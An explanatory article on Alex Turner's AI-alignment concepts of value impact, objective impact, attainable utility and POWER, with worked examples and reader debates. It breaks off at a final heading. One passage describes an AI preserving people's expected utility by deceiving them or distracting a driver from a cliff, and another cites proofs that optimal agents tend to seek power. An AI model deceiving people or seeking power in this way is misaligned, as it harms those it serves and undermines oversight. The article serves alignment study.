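# Value impact: when an action harms only goals like one's own

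## Goals, possibilities and attainable utility

Value impact is a concept from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. An event has value impact on someone when it reduces how well goals much like theirs can be achieved but leaves most other goals about as achievable as before. The counterpart of value impact is objective impact, which matters to agents in the same position whatever their goals. The alignment researcher Alex Turner set out both concepts in "Reframing Impact", a series of posts from 2019 and 2020. Both are based on attainable utility (AU), which measures how well an agent could achieve a given goal from a given position.

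Turner was looking for an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an AI system's behaviour affects things, so that designers can penalise the system for scoring high. In the opening post, *Reframing Impact*, he claims that such a measure would be the first proposed safeguard with a chance of stopping a powerful agent with an imperfect objective "without assuming anything about the objective". He argues that the alternatives fall short. A quantilizer picks at random among the better plans in some base distribution rather than taking the best one, but someone has to supply a base distribution that is safe to sample from, and the share of catastrophic plans in it may grow as the agent gains power. Value learning, in which a system infers human values, doesn't protect against errors in that inference. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, helps little if the system's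 early moves have left people unable to correct it, though Turner exempts Paul Christiano's broader version of the idea from this criticism.

*Reframing Impact*, the contents page by TurnTrout (2019), Turner's username on the forum LessWrong, divides the series into three parts. The first covers what impact is. The later parts cover why capable AI systems would have an incentive to affect people catastrophically, and how to build systems without that incentive. Turner (2019) explains in *Deducing Impact* that he starts with human intuitions because he wants to know why AIs might have catastrophic effects on us, and the first step is to know what makes anything a big deal to anyone.

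### A world with three states

The formal version of the theory uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). The model has a set of states, which are the situations the world can be in, and a set of actions the agent can take in each state. A transition rule determines which state follows when the agent takes a given action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner first leaves out the reward function, so the model describes what can happen but not what anybody wants. One can then add different goals to the same world, each as its own reward function, and compare how they fare.

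His simplest example has three states, which he draws as coloured dots. Suppose instead that a walker stands at a fork. One path leads to a lake and the other to a summit, each one step away, and a walker who reaches either place stays there. Let γ be 0.9.

A possibility is one course the future could take from a given state under some way of acting. Turner writes it as a list of discounted visits, with one entry per state. If the walker goes to the lake, she is at the fork only at the start, which counts 1. She is at the lake on every later step, which counts 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, for a total of 9. She never reaches the summit, so this possibility is (1, 9, 0). The other possibility open to her at the fork is (1, 0, 9). Someone already at the lake has only (0, 10, 0), and someone at the summit has only (0, 0, 10). The entries always add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), so the walker's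 choices affect only how that total is divided among the states.

To get the attainable utility of a goal, take each possibility available at the current state, multiply its entries by the goal's rewards for the matching states, add up, and keep the highest total:

For a goal R, each possibility f has a value, which is the sum of f(x) × R(x) over all states x. The attainable utility (AU) of R at state s is the largest such value among the possibilities available at s.

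Reinforcement learning textbooks call this the optimal value function. Here it is for three goals: the first gives reward 1 for each step at the lake, the second for each step at the summit, and the third for each step at either.

| Goal | AU at the fork | AU at the lake | AU at the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim (lake only) | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Climb (summit only) | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Be out of town (lake or summit) | 9 | 10 | 10 |

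Stepping from the fork to the lake raises the swimming goal from 9 to 10 and lowers the climbing goal from 9 to 0. Turner calls this opportunity cost, and he proves that an environment contains it exactly when at least one of its states offers more than one possibility.

Turner calls the whole table, extended to every goal one could write down, the AU landscape. He introduces it with people choosing where to found a settlement. They ask whether the water is drinkable, how fertile the soil is and whether the hills hold anything to trade. Each answer is in effect a measure of the attainable utility of some goal if they settle there. Gold-bearing rock adds nothing until the settlers have the tools to break it. Fouling the river lowers the attainable utility of one goal, while ploughing a field raises that of another. If the sea floods a forest, the deer's attainable utility for the goal of survival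 collapses and the fish's rises. The same flood affects attainable utility differently depending on an agent's capabilities, goals, knowledge and location.

Turner proves that in finite deterministic models, the landscape, the set of possibilities and the bare environment each determine the other two, up to a relabelling of states. The landscape therefore keeps all the detail about the environment except the state labels. Knowing the optimal values of only as many goals as there are states is enough to rebuild the environment. The table illustrates why. The swimming goal is worth 10 at the lake and 9 at the fork, and 9 is 10 discounted once, so the lake must be one step from the fork. The goal is worth 0 at the summit, so no route leads from there to the lake.

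### Impact as a change in what one can get

*Deducing Impact* ends with an exercise. Turner describes several scenes, including an asteroid strike, a traffic jam and a faraway star exploding over a sleeping alien, and gives readers fifteen minutes to find one sentence of everyday language that explains which of these are big deals, and to whom. His own answer, in the next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, is that asking how big a deal something is means asking, "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" The impact is that change. If a landslide closes the path to the summit while a walker is still at the fork, attainable utility falls from 9 to 0 for a walker who wants to climb and stays at 9 for one who wants to swim.

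Turner measures change against what the agent would otherwise have expected. His example is the sun going supernova, which he admits it has too little mass to do. For people on Earth who learn of it now, hardly anything could be worse. But if they had grown up expecting it, Turner argues, the big deal would be discovering that the sun would *not* explode. To us, the sun's failure to explode has zero impact because we expected nothing else. By the same reasoning, an explosion that everyone had always expected would have no impact when it came, since their estimate of what they could achieve would already have taken it into account.

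Not everyone shares this intuition. In the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, a commenter wrote that life in a world that suddenly turns off is business as usual until the cutoff, and that this does not feel impactful. Turner was puzzled and asked whether learning that your family won't die in a week or so would really not feel like a big deal. The commenter replied that when doomsday cults live through their appointed date, their members wonder what to do next rather than act as if they had come into a fortune. The commenter added that learning of the solar system's finite lifespan does not automatically take away everything one has lived for. The cult example may only show that people who profess a belief about the end of the world seldom plan their lives by it. If so, their expectations changed less when the date passed than their creed suggests.

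A difference in utility can be expressed in more than one way. One reader who tried the exercise proposed measuring impact as a percentage of what the agent had expected. Another replied that percentages put losses in the wrong order. If an agent's utility falls from 100 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, the second fall is larger in percentage terms (100% against 99%), although the agent would give up far more to prevent the first. Subtraction puts the two losses in the right order.

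### What an agent could do and what it expects to do

So far "attainable" has meant attainable by the best available plan. People do not feel their prospects in quite that way, since they also have beliefs about what they will actually do. Turner distinguishes what an agent could achieve by acting optimally from what it predicts it will achieve, given how it expects to behave. The first is close to the optimal value function in the table, and the second is known in reinforcement learning as an on-policy prediction.

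The two readings can easily give different values. Suppose a walker wants only to reach the summit but knows that he loses his nerve at heights and will end up at the lake. His attainable utility at the fork is 9 on the first reading and 0 on the second. When the landslide closes the summit path, the first value falls by 9 and the second stays the same, and if he is honest with himself, the news will not shock him much.

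Turner ties the felt shock to the second reading. He identifies the shock with the temporal-difference error, which learning algorithms use to correct their predictions. This error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value predicted before the step. A walker who sets out to swim and arrives at the lake has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. If she follows a wrong signpost and ends up on the summit, her error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9.

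Value impact is defined by the best possibilities open to a goal, so it belongs with the first reading. Only the first reading has exact mathematics behind it. Nobody knows how to formalise the way an agent forms sensible beliefs about its own later decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, and Turner leaves that process as a black box. The first reading also answers a question from the comments about how attainable utility differs from the expected utility of ordinary decision theory. In the reinforcement-learning setting, attainable utility is one particular expected utility, the expected return under the optimal policy.

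Either way, the agent works from its beliefs about the world, which may be false. In a comment on the next post in the series, John Wentworth noted that a utility function takes as its inputs the variables in an agent's model, which need not correspond to anything real. Somebody who believes in ghosts, for example, may care whether the ghosts are happy. An AI told to preserve that person's *expected* utility can succeed by keeping the person deceived. If it is told to preserve the true utility instead, it is hard to say what that would mean, since there are no ghosts. Turner agreed, and added that an AI that protects people's estimates of their own prospects would have reason to distract a driver who is about to notice a cliff ahead. He concluded that the formal definitions, which describe why things matter to people and not what to build, are not yet good enough to give an AI as its explicit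 objective.

### Why physical change is the wrong yardstick

Before Turner's series, most researchers working on impact measures assumed that impact concerns how much the state of the world changes. Turner had done so himself in his first post on the subject, from 2018, which tied impact to changes in the identities of objects and used a vase as its standing example. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, rejects the whole approach. He writes that if something jumbled stars that nobody will ever be able to reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us. Small physical changes, on the other hand, can matter a great deal. When he spent three minutes looking for counterexamples to his old rule, he came up with several, including losing one's keys, failing a critical exam and going blind.

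Kaj Sotala, who had arrived at a similar model in his own work on human values, gave an example in the comments. People treat a pile of cash fifty paces ahead of them much the same as one fifty paces behind, because both are within reach. Cash on the moon is out of reach, so moving it from there to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to anyone who wanted to spend it, even though the move is far longer than fifty paces.

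Turner's other argument concerns ontology, a person's picture of what the world is made of. If the feeling of impact tracked the world's state directly, the tracking would either shift with the person's ontology or stay fixed. If it shifted, someone confused about what things are made of should also be confused about what is a big deal. But Turner predicts that a person with no idea what anything is made of would feel the same about a $20,000 bonus as they would on a normal day. If the tracking stayed fixed, an ontological crisis should not affect it. Such a crisis can occur when a person takes physics to heart and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner went through one and remembers being unsure, while it lasted, what was a big deal. The attainable-utility account implies this uncertainty, since a person who doubts that anything has value cannot tell whether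 there is any utility to lose.

The evidence here is thin, just a prediction about an imagined bonus and one man's memory of a bad period. The stars and the money are stronger evidence, and they support the limited conclusion Turner draws in his notes, that something must differ physically for an event to have impact, but a physical difference is not enough.

Ricardo Meneghin objected to the stars example, asking how anyone knows that the jumbling is a huge change when no real agent compares complete descriptions of the universe. An agent has an internal representation, and a useful one gives no weight to the air molecules the agent displaces as it moves and a lot of weight to whatever affects its plans, including human beings. Change in that representation would already be a measure of impact. This is a good reply to anyone who counts particles, but the weights come from what the agent is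 trying to do, so the measure still depends on goals. Turner's post already addresses a similar proposal, which defines impact as a change in our ability to reach different world states, "weighted by how much we care". In his view, this is a roundabout version of his own theory. Another problem is that an AI's weights would reflect its own goals and not ours.

Daniel Filan doubted the method of analysing the English word "impact". To design a low-impact AI, he suggested collecting situations in which a system might do harm and looking for what they have in common. TurnTrout answered that starting from the word was largely a choice about how to present the ideas. He said that people's intuitions about impact were clear and led directly to what one wants from such an AI, and that he would have taken another approach if they had been misleading. He added that people arguing over test cases tend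 to mix up separate worries when nobody has first said what the measure is for.

### Is the definition a tautology?

A reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* struggled to see how its claim could be otherwise, since of course nothing is a big deal to someone unless it affects their ability to get what they want. Turner agreed, replying "Well, the claim is tautological, after all!", but argued that earlier writers on impact had overlooked it. As evidence he cited a blog post about relative reachability, an earlier impact measure. The post defines a side effect as an unnecessary disruption of the agent's environment. A robot that knocks over a vase while carrying boxes has caused a side effect, because it could have gone round the vase, but a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette has not. Turner rewrote the passage so that the broken vase still counts as a side effect, but because *we* cannot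 easily repair it, which bases the judgement on how the damage affects people rather than on the disruption to the environment.

Other commenters offered counterexamples. One asked whether there is no impact on a taxi driver with no preference among destinations when a passenger names an address, which changes the driver's whole plan for the next half hour. In another, you learn that an alien planet has been vaporised. You could never have affected it, and its joy and suffering cancelled out exactly by your own moral standards. The commenter who proposed this case said that the news still feels like a big deal, but suggested that the feeling is only a proxy for effects on our values, and that contrived cases can trigger it by mistake. Turner replied that both cases feel to him like learning a fact, which is a different feeling from the one he means.

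That answer would be too easy if the claim were purely psychological, because Turner could give it to any counterexample. He does make a psychological claim. By the end of the series he put 95% on the proposition that attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted, a figure that would make no sense for a tautology. His support for it is informal: his own reactions and those of about twenty people he had shown the early posts. But the definition doesn't depend on that claim. In the opening post, *Reframing Impact*, he asks readers to judge whether the thing he is pointing at deserves the name "impact", not whether it is what they had in mind beforehand. Read this way, the definition stipulates a quantity, the change in how well an agent can achieve a goal, and one can compute it for the taxi driver (zero) or the stranded climber (−9) without asking how either of them feels.

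## What value impact is, case by case

A change in attainable utility shows how much one goal has lost. Whether that loss is a value impact depends on what happened to other goals at the same time. The landslide on the summit path has value impact on people who want to climb, because it ruins climbing but leaves swimming and getting out of town as they were. If the walker breaks her leg at the fork instead, the impact on her is objective, because attainable utility falls to 0 for all three goals and she is in trouble whatever she wanted to do that day.

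### Turner's two statements

Turner first drew this distinction in *Value Impact* (2019), where he treats an event's impact on someone as the sum of two parts. Value impact is what is important "to agents like you", and objective impact is what is important "to agents in general", whatever their objectives. In 2020 he restated the idea in terms of possibilities, just after a post in *Reframing Impact* on why agents seek power. Value impact occurs when the best possibilities become unavailable, or get worse, "only for goals much like yours".

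Read literally, the 2019 wording is too broad. It includes an asteroid heading for your town, which is important to agents like you because it is important to everybody in town. The word "only" in the 2020 version excludes the asteroid. The newer wording also specifies that agents "like you" are those who want similar things, whatever their bodies, savings or addresses. How similar their goals must be is open to dispute.

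Attainable utility depends only on the best future open to a goal. If two equally short paths lead to the summit and a landslide closes one, the climber's attainable utility is still 9, so the landslide has no impact on her. The best future can also get worse while staying open. If somebody builds a noisy car park on the summit, she can still climb there, but every step she spends at the top is worth less to her.

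The 2020 sentence mentions only losses, but Turner applies the term to gains as well. When one reader kept confusing the two kinds of impact, Turner gave the example of Mary, who gets a raise and hears from Bob that he likes her. The raise is an objective impact and Bob's news is a value impact, and both are good for her.

### Pebbles and torture

Two comparisons help to distinguish value impact from objective impact. The first gives the agent a different goal but keeps it in the same position. If the loss disappears, it is a value impact. The second keeps the agent's original goal but moves the agent somewhere else. If the loss disappears then, and an agent with almost any goal would have suffered it in the original position, it is an objective impact.

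Turner's first case is set on the planet Pebblia, home to robots called Pebblehoarders, who morally value collections of pebbles. He adapted them from the Pebblesorters in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. *Value Impact* explains that he made them robots to emphasize how pointless their concern looks to humans. One day every pebble on the planet turns into a block of obsidian, which all Pebblehoarders know to be worthless. To one Pebblehoarder, XYZ, the universe now feels dead and empty. Turner compares this to the despair humans would feel if somebody pushed the Earth off a cliff and it shattered on the ground.

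The event harms only goals that depend on pebbles. XYZ can still move about, build things and talk to its neighbours. A human visitor could stand in the middle of the obsidian without losing anything she cared about, and Turner suspects she would mostly worry about how the event might affect relations between humans and Pebblehoarders. This is a value impact because the loss depends on the agent's goal.

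Moving XYZ to another planet makes the result less obvious. Turner imagines a Pebblehoarder colony and says that the effect on it depends on what the colonists value. The transformation on Pebblia is terrible news for them too if they care about the total number of pebble collections anywhere, but it doesn't matter to them if each cares only about its own collection. "Pebblehoarder" therefore covers at least two different goals.

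How much XYZ has lost also depends on whether anyone can make more pebbles. Turner allows that Pebblehoarder civilisation might recover, and says that the loss feels complete if XYZ doesn't know that new pebbles are possible. One of his readers argued that the event hardly affects Pebblehoarders in the long run, since their planet holds only a tiny share of the matter in the universe that they could turn into pebbles. Both can be right, because XYZ's despair follows its own prediction of what will happen, while the reader is judging the best plan available. If pebbles are easy to make, the value impact on XYZ's goal is small, even if XYZ despairs.

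In the next case, people on Earth learn that someone is torturing humans on a very distant planet called Iniron. The torture harms the goals that give weight to human suffering, and it does so at any distance, since a person who cares about the victims cares about them wherever she is. XYZ is indifferent because no pebbles are at stake. Turner adds that even if XYZ were on Iniron, it would soon be thinking about what the news meant for its own concerns.

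The torture doesn't make anyone on Earth less capable. People there can still carry out every plan they had the day before, but unless they can stop the torture, every future open to them now includes it. Their best options are still available but are worse than before. The victims, however, can do very little to pursue any goal while they are being tortured. The same event therefore has value impact on sympathetic people far away and objective impact on the victims.

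A reader who worked through these cases was puzzled about what changes on the day people learn about Iniron, if the torture there began years earlier. Turner answered, in a comment under *Attainable Utility Theory*, that people feel impacted when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. An observer who knew everything would date the loss to the start of the torture. People on Earth feel it when the news arrives, because until then they had overestimated how good the future could be.

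### One asteroid, four observers

Turner then has an asteroid strike the Earth and asks how big a deal it is to a human and to a Pebblehoarder, each placed first on Earth and then on Pebblia. This is the most useful of his cases because it changes the goal and the location separately.

| | On Earth | On Pebblia |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Dies, and loses the Earth and its people | Survives, but loses the Earth and its people |
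| Pebblehoarder | Dies, and can hoard no more pebbles | Loses nothing |

On Earth the goal makes little difference. As *Value Impact* puts it, "you can't hoard pebbles if you're dead", and you can't play the piano or raise children either. On Pebblia the harm depends entirely on the goal. A Pebblehoarder there has no reason to mind, but a human beside it has lost nearly everyone she cares about, even though she is safe and has the same abilities as before. Turner says that people would feel that loss from anywhere in the cosmos.

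The asteroid has objective impact on whoever is on Earth and value impact on anyone who cares about the Earth, wherever they are. A human on Earth suffers both. If a spaceship picked her up an hour before the strike, she would escape the objective impact, but the value impact would stay the same.

The asteroid in the table is meant to be large enough to kill everyone on the planet. In the discussion of *Value Impact*, a reader complained that nobody had told him what the strike would do, so he hadn't realised it was supposed to be bad for everyone on Earth. He said he would have agreed at once if the asteroid had landed near the agent or caused a massive catastrophe. He also pointed out that an asteroid might destroy pebbles or, depending on what counts as a pebble, make new ones. In that case, the bottom right-hand cell is correct only for a Pebblehoarder that doesn't care about pebbles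 on other planets.

### Traffic jams and floods

A traffic jam may look like a value impact on commuters, but it isn't one, because their loss depends on their position rather than their tastes. Turner uses the jam to illustrate the idea that impact is in the eye of the beholder. Commuters who are late for work are furious about it, while a driver in an open lane listens to music and doesn't care.

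But suppose the two drivers swap goals and stay in their lanes. The music lover is now stuck in the jam and can't get to the cinema, the airport or his sister's house. The former commuter, in the open lane, now has to be at work by nine and gets there in good time. One reader noticed that the jam is bad for most goals a person there could have, given that people there travel by car, so its impact on them is mainly objective. Goals still affect the size of the loss. A driver taking someone to hospital loses far more than one going shopping, and a driver who only wants to finish an audiobook loses nothing. Similarly, but on a larger scale, Turner calls the exploding sun objectively impactful for someone on Earth because it matters to almost any agent in that person's position, whereas an alien near a distant star is in no danger from it.

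In the flooded forest example, the deer and the fish share a place and the goal of survival, but their bodies can do different things. An agent's vantage point includes its capabilities as well as its place and time, so this is also a difference in position. The deer can't feed, rest or look after its young in the flood, and a deer with a quite different goal would still be drowning. The fish gains new water, which is useful for most things a fish might do. The flood therefore has objective impact on both animals, in opposite directions.

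The same flood can have a value impact on somebody with an unusual stake in the forest. A botanist who lives on high ground in the next valley has spent thirty years studying a fern that grows only in that forest. Her neighbours hardly notice the flood, and she keeps her house, her health and her salary, but she can no longer finish her study of the living fern.

### Events that combine both kinds

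Turner asks readers to divide something that recently affected them into its value and objective parts. In his example, a promotion, the value part is that he cares about the new position, and the objective part is the cash, which people can use for lots of things. Someone who found the new job dull would still gain from the higher pay. A promotion without a raise would appeal mainly to people who want that kind of work, although a senior post usually also brings contacts and influence, which are useful for many purposes.

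We can divide an everyday loss in the same way. Suppose a small fire in a cupboard destroys a family's only photograph album. The family can eat, work and travel as before. The album had little resale value, so the general loss is not much more than the price of a new cupboard door. But the daughter had hoped to show her children what her grandmother looked like as a girl, and now she can't. Her cousins share that loss, and perhaps a local historian does too. This is almost purely a value impact. If the fire spreads and burns the house down, it also has a large objective impact, because having nowhere to live makes most goals harder to achieve.

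The size of the album's value impact depends on what else exists. If an uncle scanned the photographs years ago and the daughter can ask him for the files, the best future for her goal is nearly as good as it was before the fire. She may still miss the album itself, with its smell and the pencilled names under the pictures. In that case she had two goals, to keep the images and to keep the album, and the scans help with only the first.

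Losing money can also be both an objective impact and a value impact. A reader asked Turner how to classify money, since people use it as a means to other things but also value it in itself. For most people, losing their savings is an objective impact because savings serve so many purposes. For a miser who likes to count his coins, it is a value impact as well. Kaj Sotala describes how such attachments might form in a comment on TurnTrout's post about the state of the world. In his view, people come to value for its own sake what they first wanted for the rewards it led to, as when a child who has been praised enough for sharing toys goes on sharing without the praise. If he is right, something can start as a means to many ends and become a goal in itself, so that losing it is a value impact as well as an objective one.

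Sotala also mentions a complicating case, in which an athlete has to give up sport because of a disability. She may have thought of sport as a fundamental part of who she was, but in time she may adjust and build an identity around something else. The disability takes away abilities that serve many goals, which is an objective impact, and ends her sporting career, which is a value impact. Once she cares about other things, she may no longer feel the loss of her career. The value impact on her old goal is still as large, because the definition compares how well the same goal can be achieved before and after the event, but she no longer has that goal. The Pebblehoarders' possible recovery raises the same issue, since they could either learn to make new pebbles, which would let them achieve their old goal again, or learn to love obsidian, which would replace it.

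The distinction also applies to damage within one mind. In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner imagines losing his capacity to like anything. That feels terrible to him, but not as bad as things could get, because he also has preferences about the world that don't depend on his own enjoyment. He then imagines losing the capacity to want, in the neuroscientific sense of whatever motivates a person to act. He compares this to losing much of his executive function, the ability to plan and carry out plans. Good things might still happen to him, but he would be much less likely to bring them about. Turner doesn't label the two losses, but the earlier comparisons suggest that losing enjoyment is closer to a value impact, since it damages the goals that include enjoyment, while losing motivation is closer to an objective impact, since it damages nearly every goal the person could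 have.

### What "objective" does not mean

Turner calls an impact objective if it doesn't depend on the agent's values. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, which suggests something true for everyone everywhere, because the impact may still depend on where and when the agent is. His example in *Value Impact* is somebody who finds $100. That matters to an agent at that point in space and time whatever its goals are, but it doesn't make everyone in the universe $100 better off.

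Whether the money is useful also depends on the surroundings. The reader who had questioned the asteroid also noticed that some of Turner's examples of objective impact were more general than others. Staying alive is useful to agents nearly everywhere, but cash would be useless on Pebblia if the locals traded only pebbles for pebbles. Turner agreed that the importance of resources such as cash depends heavily on context and comes from how they affect future possibilities. So the $100 is an objective gain for people who live among shops that accept dollars, but it wouldn't help someone stranded on the Moon. Turner says that a person who landed there unprepared would die quickly and could achieve almost none of her goals, including the goal of living on the Moon.

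A harm confined to one place or one person is not necessarily a value impact, because how far a harm extends in space is separate from how many kinds of goal it damages. Being locked in a room is a very local objective impact, because it affects only the person inside but gets in the way of almost anything that person could want to do. The torture on Iniron has value impact on sympathetic people at any distance. A reader asked Turner about someone who might either host a meetup or go for a long bike ride, until a pandemic takes away one of the options. The reader thought this loss would have personal impact but no objective impact. Turner replied that being confined is objectively impactful, and that it might also have some narrow value impact, for instance if the person couldn't see their family.

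Calling an impact "objective" also doesn't make it more important than a value impact. For most people, learning about Iniron, a value impact, would be far worse than losing $100, an objective one. One commenter on *Value Impact* concluded that survival and the freedom to pursue one's goals matter more than getting the specific things one wants, but the definitions don't imply that ranking. Turner says elsewhere that the two kinds only divide up the total impact on an agent and don't trade off against each other.

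Even the worst objective impacts don't affect every goal. An agent that thinks every outcome is equally good loses nothing when the asteroid hits. Turner addresses this objection in an appendix to *Value Impact*. He says that human values aren't like that, and that people are unlikely to meet or build such an agent because it wouldn't do much. He adds that in a reasonable formal treatment, these goals are only a small share of all possible goals. He therefore uses "agents in general" to mean nearly all agents in a given position, and leaves the indifferent ones out of the discussion.

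He also finds it surprising that objective impact exists at all. AI alignment researchers are used to results of the opposite kind, such as that no learning method does best on every problem and no argument would persuade every possible mind. One might likewise have expected that nothing would matter to agents regardless of their goals. A commenter on *Value Impact* suggested that objective impact comes from steps that are useful for many different goals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. Turner illustrates it with air travel. If you want to get quickly to a random place on Earth, your best route will usually start at the airport, so closing the airport hurts people with very different destinations. By contrast, if a single foreign village loses its only landing strip, only people who wanted to go there suffer.

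### Value impact and opportunity cost

Value impact is easy to confuse with opportunity cost, because in both cases some goals do worse than others. Opportunity cost arises when an agent's own choice moves it towards the best possibilities for one goal and away from those for another. Turner's examples include watching television when you could be reading, staying up to read his post when you could be asleep, and going for a hike, which is worse for the goal of staying as close to an airport as possible.

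An opportunity cost and a value impact can involve the same changes in attainable utility. If the walker at the fork came to swim, her step to the lake has an opportunity cost but is no misfortune, because climbing wasn't her goal. Now suppose she came to climb, and a guide with a bad map leads her to the lake. The attainable utilities change by the same amounts, but the guide's mistake has value impact on her because it sharply reduces her ability to achieve her own goal. To tell the cases apart, you have to know what she wanted and whether she chose the move.

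One person's opportunity cost can also be another person's value impact. If a farmer drains a marsh to grow wheat, he willingly gives up whatever else he could have done with the marsh because he prefers the wheat. A birdwatcher who came every spring for the herons had no part in the decision. She can still do nearly everything else she could before, but the best futures for her particular goal are no longer possible.

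In a longer exercise from Turner, you win the lottery and spend most of the money on a majority stake in a major logging company, which fails two months later. The win is an objective gain, since the money helps with almost anything you might want. Buying the stake is an opportunity cost, because it improves your position if you want to run a logging business and worsens it if you want to sail round the world. The company's failure is mostly an objective loss, because until then you could have sold the shares and spent the money on something else. It is also a value impact if you specifically wanted to run that company, but not if you bought the shares only to make money.

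## Measuring a narrow loss against a general loss of power

Distinguishing a value impact from an objective one numerically requires a measure of how well agents with other goals would do in the same position. The closest formal tool is POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. The capitals distinguish it from power in the everyday sense. They used it to prove that agents with most goals would do best by gaining control over their surroundings. But a fall in POWER also shows how much an event harms agents in general, so one can compare it with the loss to a single goal.

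### The formula for POWER

To compute POWER, choose a set of possible goals and decide how likely each one is. Then average, over those goals, how well an agent could do from its present state:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in now.
- R is a goal drawn at random from the chosen distribution, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in s.
- V*(s) is the attainable utility of that goal at s.
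- E[…] is the average over all the goals in the distribution, with likelier goals weighing more.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022), keeps the same definition. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. Discounted totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. It does this by dividing by the sum of the discount weights from the next step onwards, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

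For the walker at the fork, γ was 0.9, so the factor is 1/9. The swimming goal has an attainable utility of 9 at the fork and 10 at the lake, where the extra point is the reward for already being there. After the subtraction and rescaling, swimming scores 1 in both places, the highest possible score when rewards never exceed 1. Climbing scores 1 at the fork and 0 at the lake.

To get the POWER of the fork itself, suppose that each goal assigns random rewards between 0 and 1 to the lake and the summit. A goal's score at the fork is the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. If a landslide closes the summit path, only the lake's reward is left, and POWER falls to 1/2. Turner and his co-authors get the same two values for states in their own example. They also get a value in between for an agent that can stay where it is or visit a second state but must come back after every visit. At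 γ = 0.9 the agent's POWER is about 0.59, because it can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

In this setting POWER can't fall below 1/2. Turner proves that when goals draw each state's reward independently from the same range, POWER is never lower than the average reward of a single state, and it gets that low only when the agent has a single possibility left. Even a dead agent scores 1/2, because the model treats death as one more state and some of these random goals reward it highly. A POWER of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has half its abilities left, and changes in POWER are more informative than its level.

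### Four outcomes and three events

This invented example doesn't come from Turner's papers. An agent is one step away from four outcomes: a pebble collection, a garden, a workshop and a harbour. It must choose one and stay there for good. Each goal gives every outcome a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and the four rewards independent.

An agent that chooses an outcome with reward r receives r at every later step, so its discounted total is r × γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. Each goal's score is therefore the largest of its four rewards, whatever γ is, and POWER is the average of the largest of four random numbers.

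That average is 0.8. Four random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into five stretches, each with an average length of 1/5, so the points lie on average at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With n outcomes, the largest reward averages n/(n + 1) and the next largest (n − 1)/(n + 1). The first formula also follows from integration. The chance that all n rewards lie below x is xⁿ, so the average of the largest is 1 minus the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1).

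Suppose one of three things happens before the agent chooses. In the disappearance, the pebbles vanish and the other outcomes stay. In the replacement, the pebbles turn into obsidian, as they did on the Pebblehoarders' planet, and the agent can choose the obsidian instead. In the collapse, only the garden remains.

| Event | POWER | Goals that lose | Average loss among them | Goals that gain | Goal that wants only pebbles |
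|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 0.8 → 0.75 | 1 in 4 | 0.2 | None | 1 → 0 |
| Replacement | 0.8 → 0.8 | 1 in 5 | 1/6 | 1 in 5, by 1/6 on average | 1 → 0 |
| Collapse | 0.8 → 0.5 | 3 in 4 | 0.4 | None | 1 → 0 |

Once the pebbles disappear, three outcomes remain, so POWER is 3/4. A goal loses only if pebbles were its favourite, which is true of a quarter of goals because each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. An agent with such a goal must settle for its second choice, and its value falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on average. A loss of 0.2 for a quarter of goals gives an average loss of 0.05 across all goals, which matches the fall in POWER.

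For the replacement, each goal needs a fifth random number, its reward for obsidian. The agent has four outcomes both before and after, so POWER is 0.8 both times. For one goal in five, pebbles rank first among all five outcomes, and the score drops from an average of 5/6 to an average of 4/6. If obsidian ranks first, the score rises by the same amount on average. For the remaining three fifths of goals, the garden, the workshop or the harbour ranks first, and the score doesn't change. The share of goals that lose is a little smaller than in the disappearance because some agents that like pebbles best among the original four outcomes like obsidian even more.

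The collapse leaves one outcome, the garden, and a POWER of 0.5. Agents that wanted the garden most lose nothing. All other agents ranked it second, third or fourth. They lose 0.4 on average, because their favourite outcome had an average reward of 0.8 and the garden gives them an average of 0.4.

A goal that gives 1 to pebbles and 0 to everything else, including obsidian, drops from 1 to 0 in all three cases, so its loss can't show which kind of event happened. The change in POWER and the share of goals that lose value do show this, but the contrast is weak in a world with only four outcomes, and a quarter of all goals is a large share to describe as "goals much like yours".

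The goal that rewards only pebbles is also far from typical. Among goals harmed by the disappearance, the average loss is 0.2, because most have a decent second choice. About 1 goal in 10,000 gives pebbles more than 0.9 and the other three outcomes less than 0.1 each. Nearly indifferent goals, which Turner set aside when he defined objective impact, are rare here too. Only about 1 goal in 270 gives all four outcomes rewards within 0.1 of each other.

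All three events are permanent. If the agent could remake the pebbles in a single step, even a goal that depends only on pebbles would lose very little. At γ = 0.9, its score would fall from 1 to 0.9 because of the one-step delay. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can move in one step from either of two states to the other, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, whatever the distribution of goals.

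### The same events with a hundred outcomes

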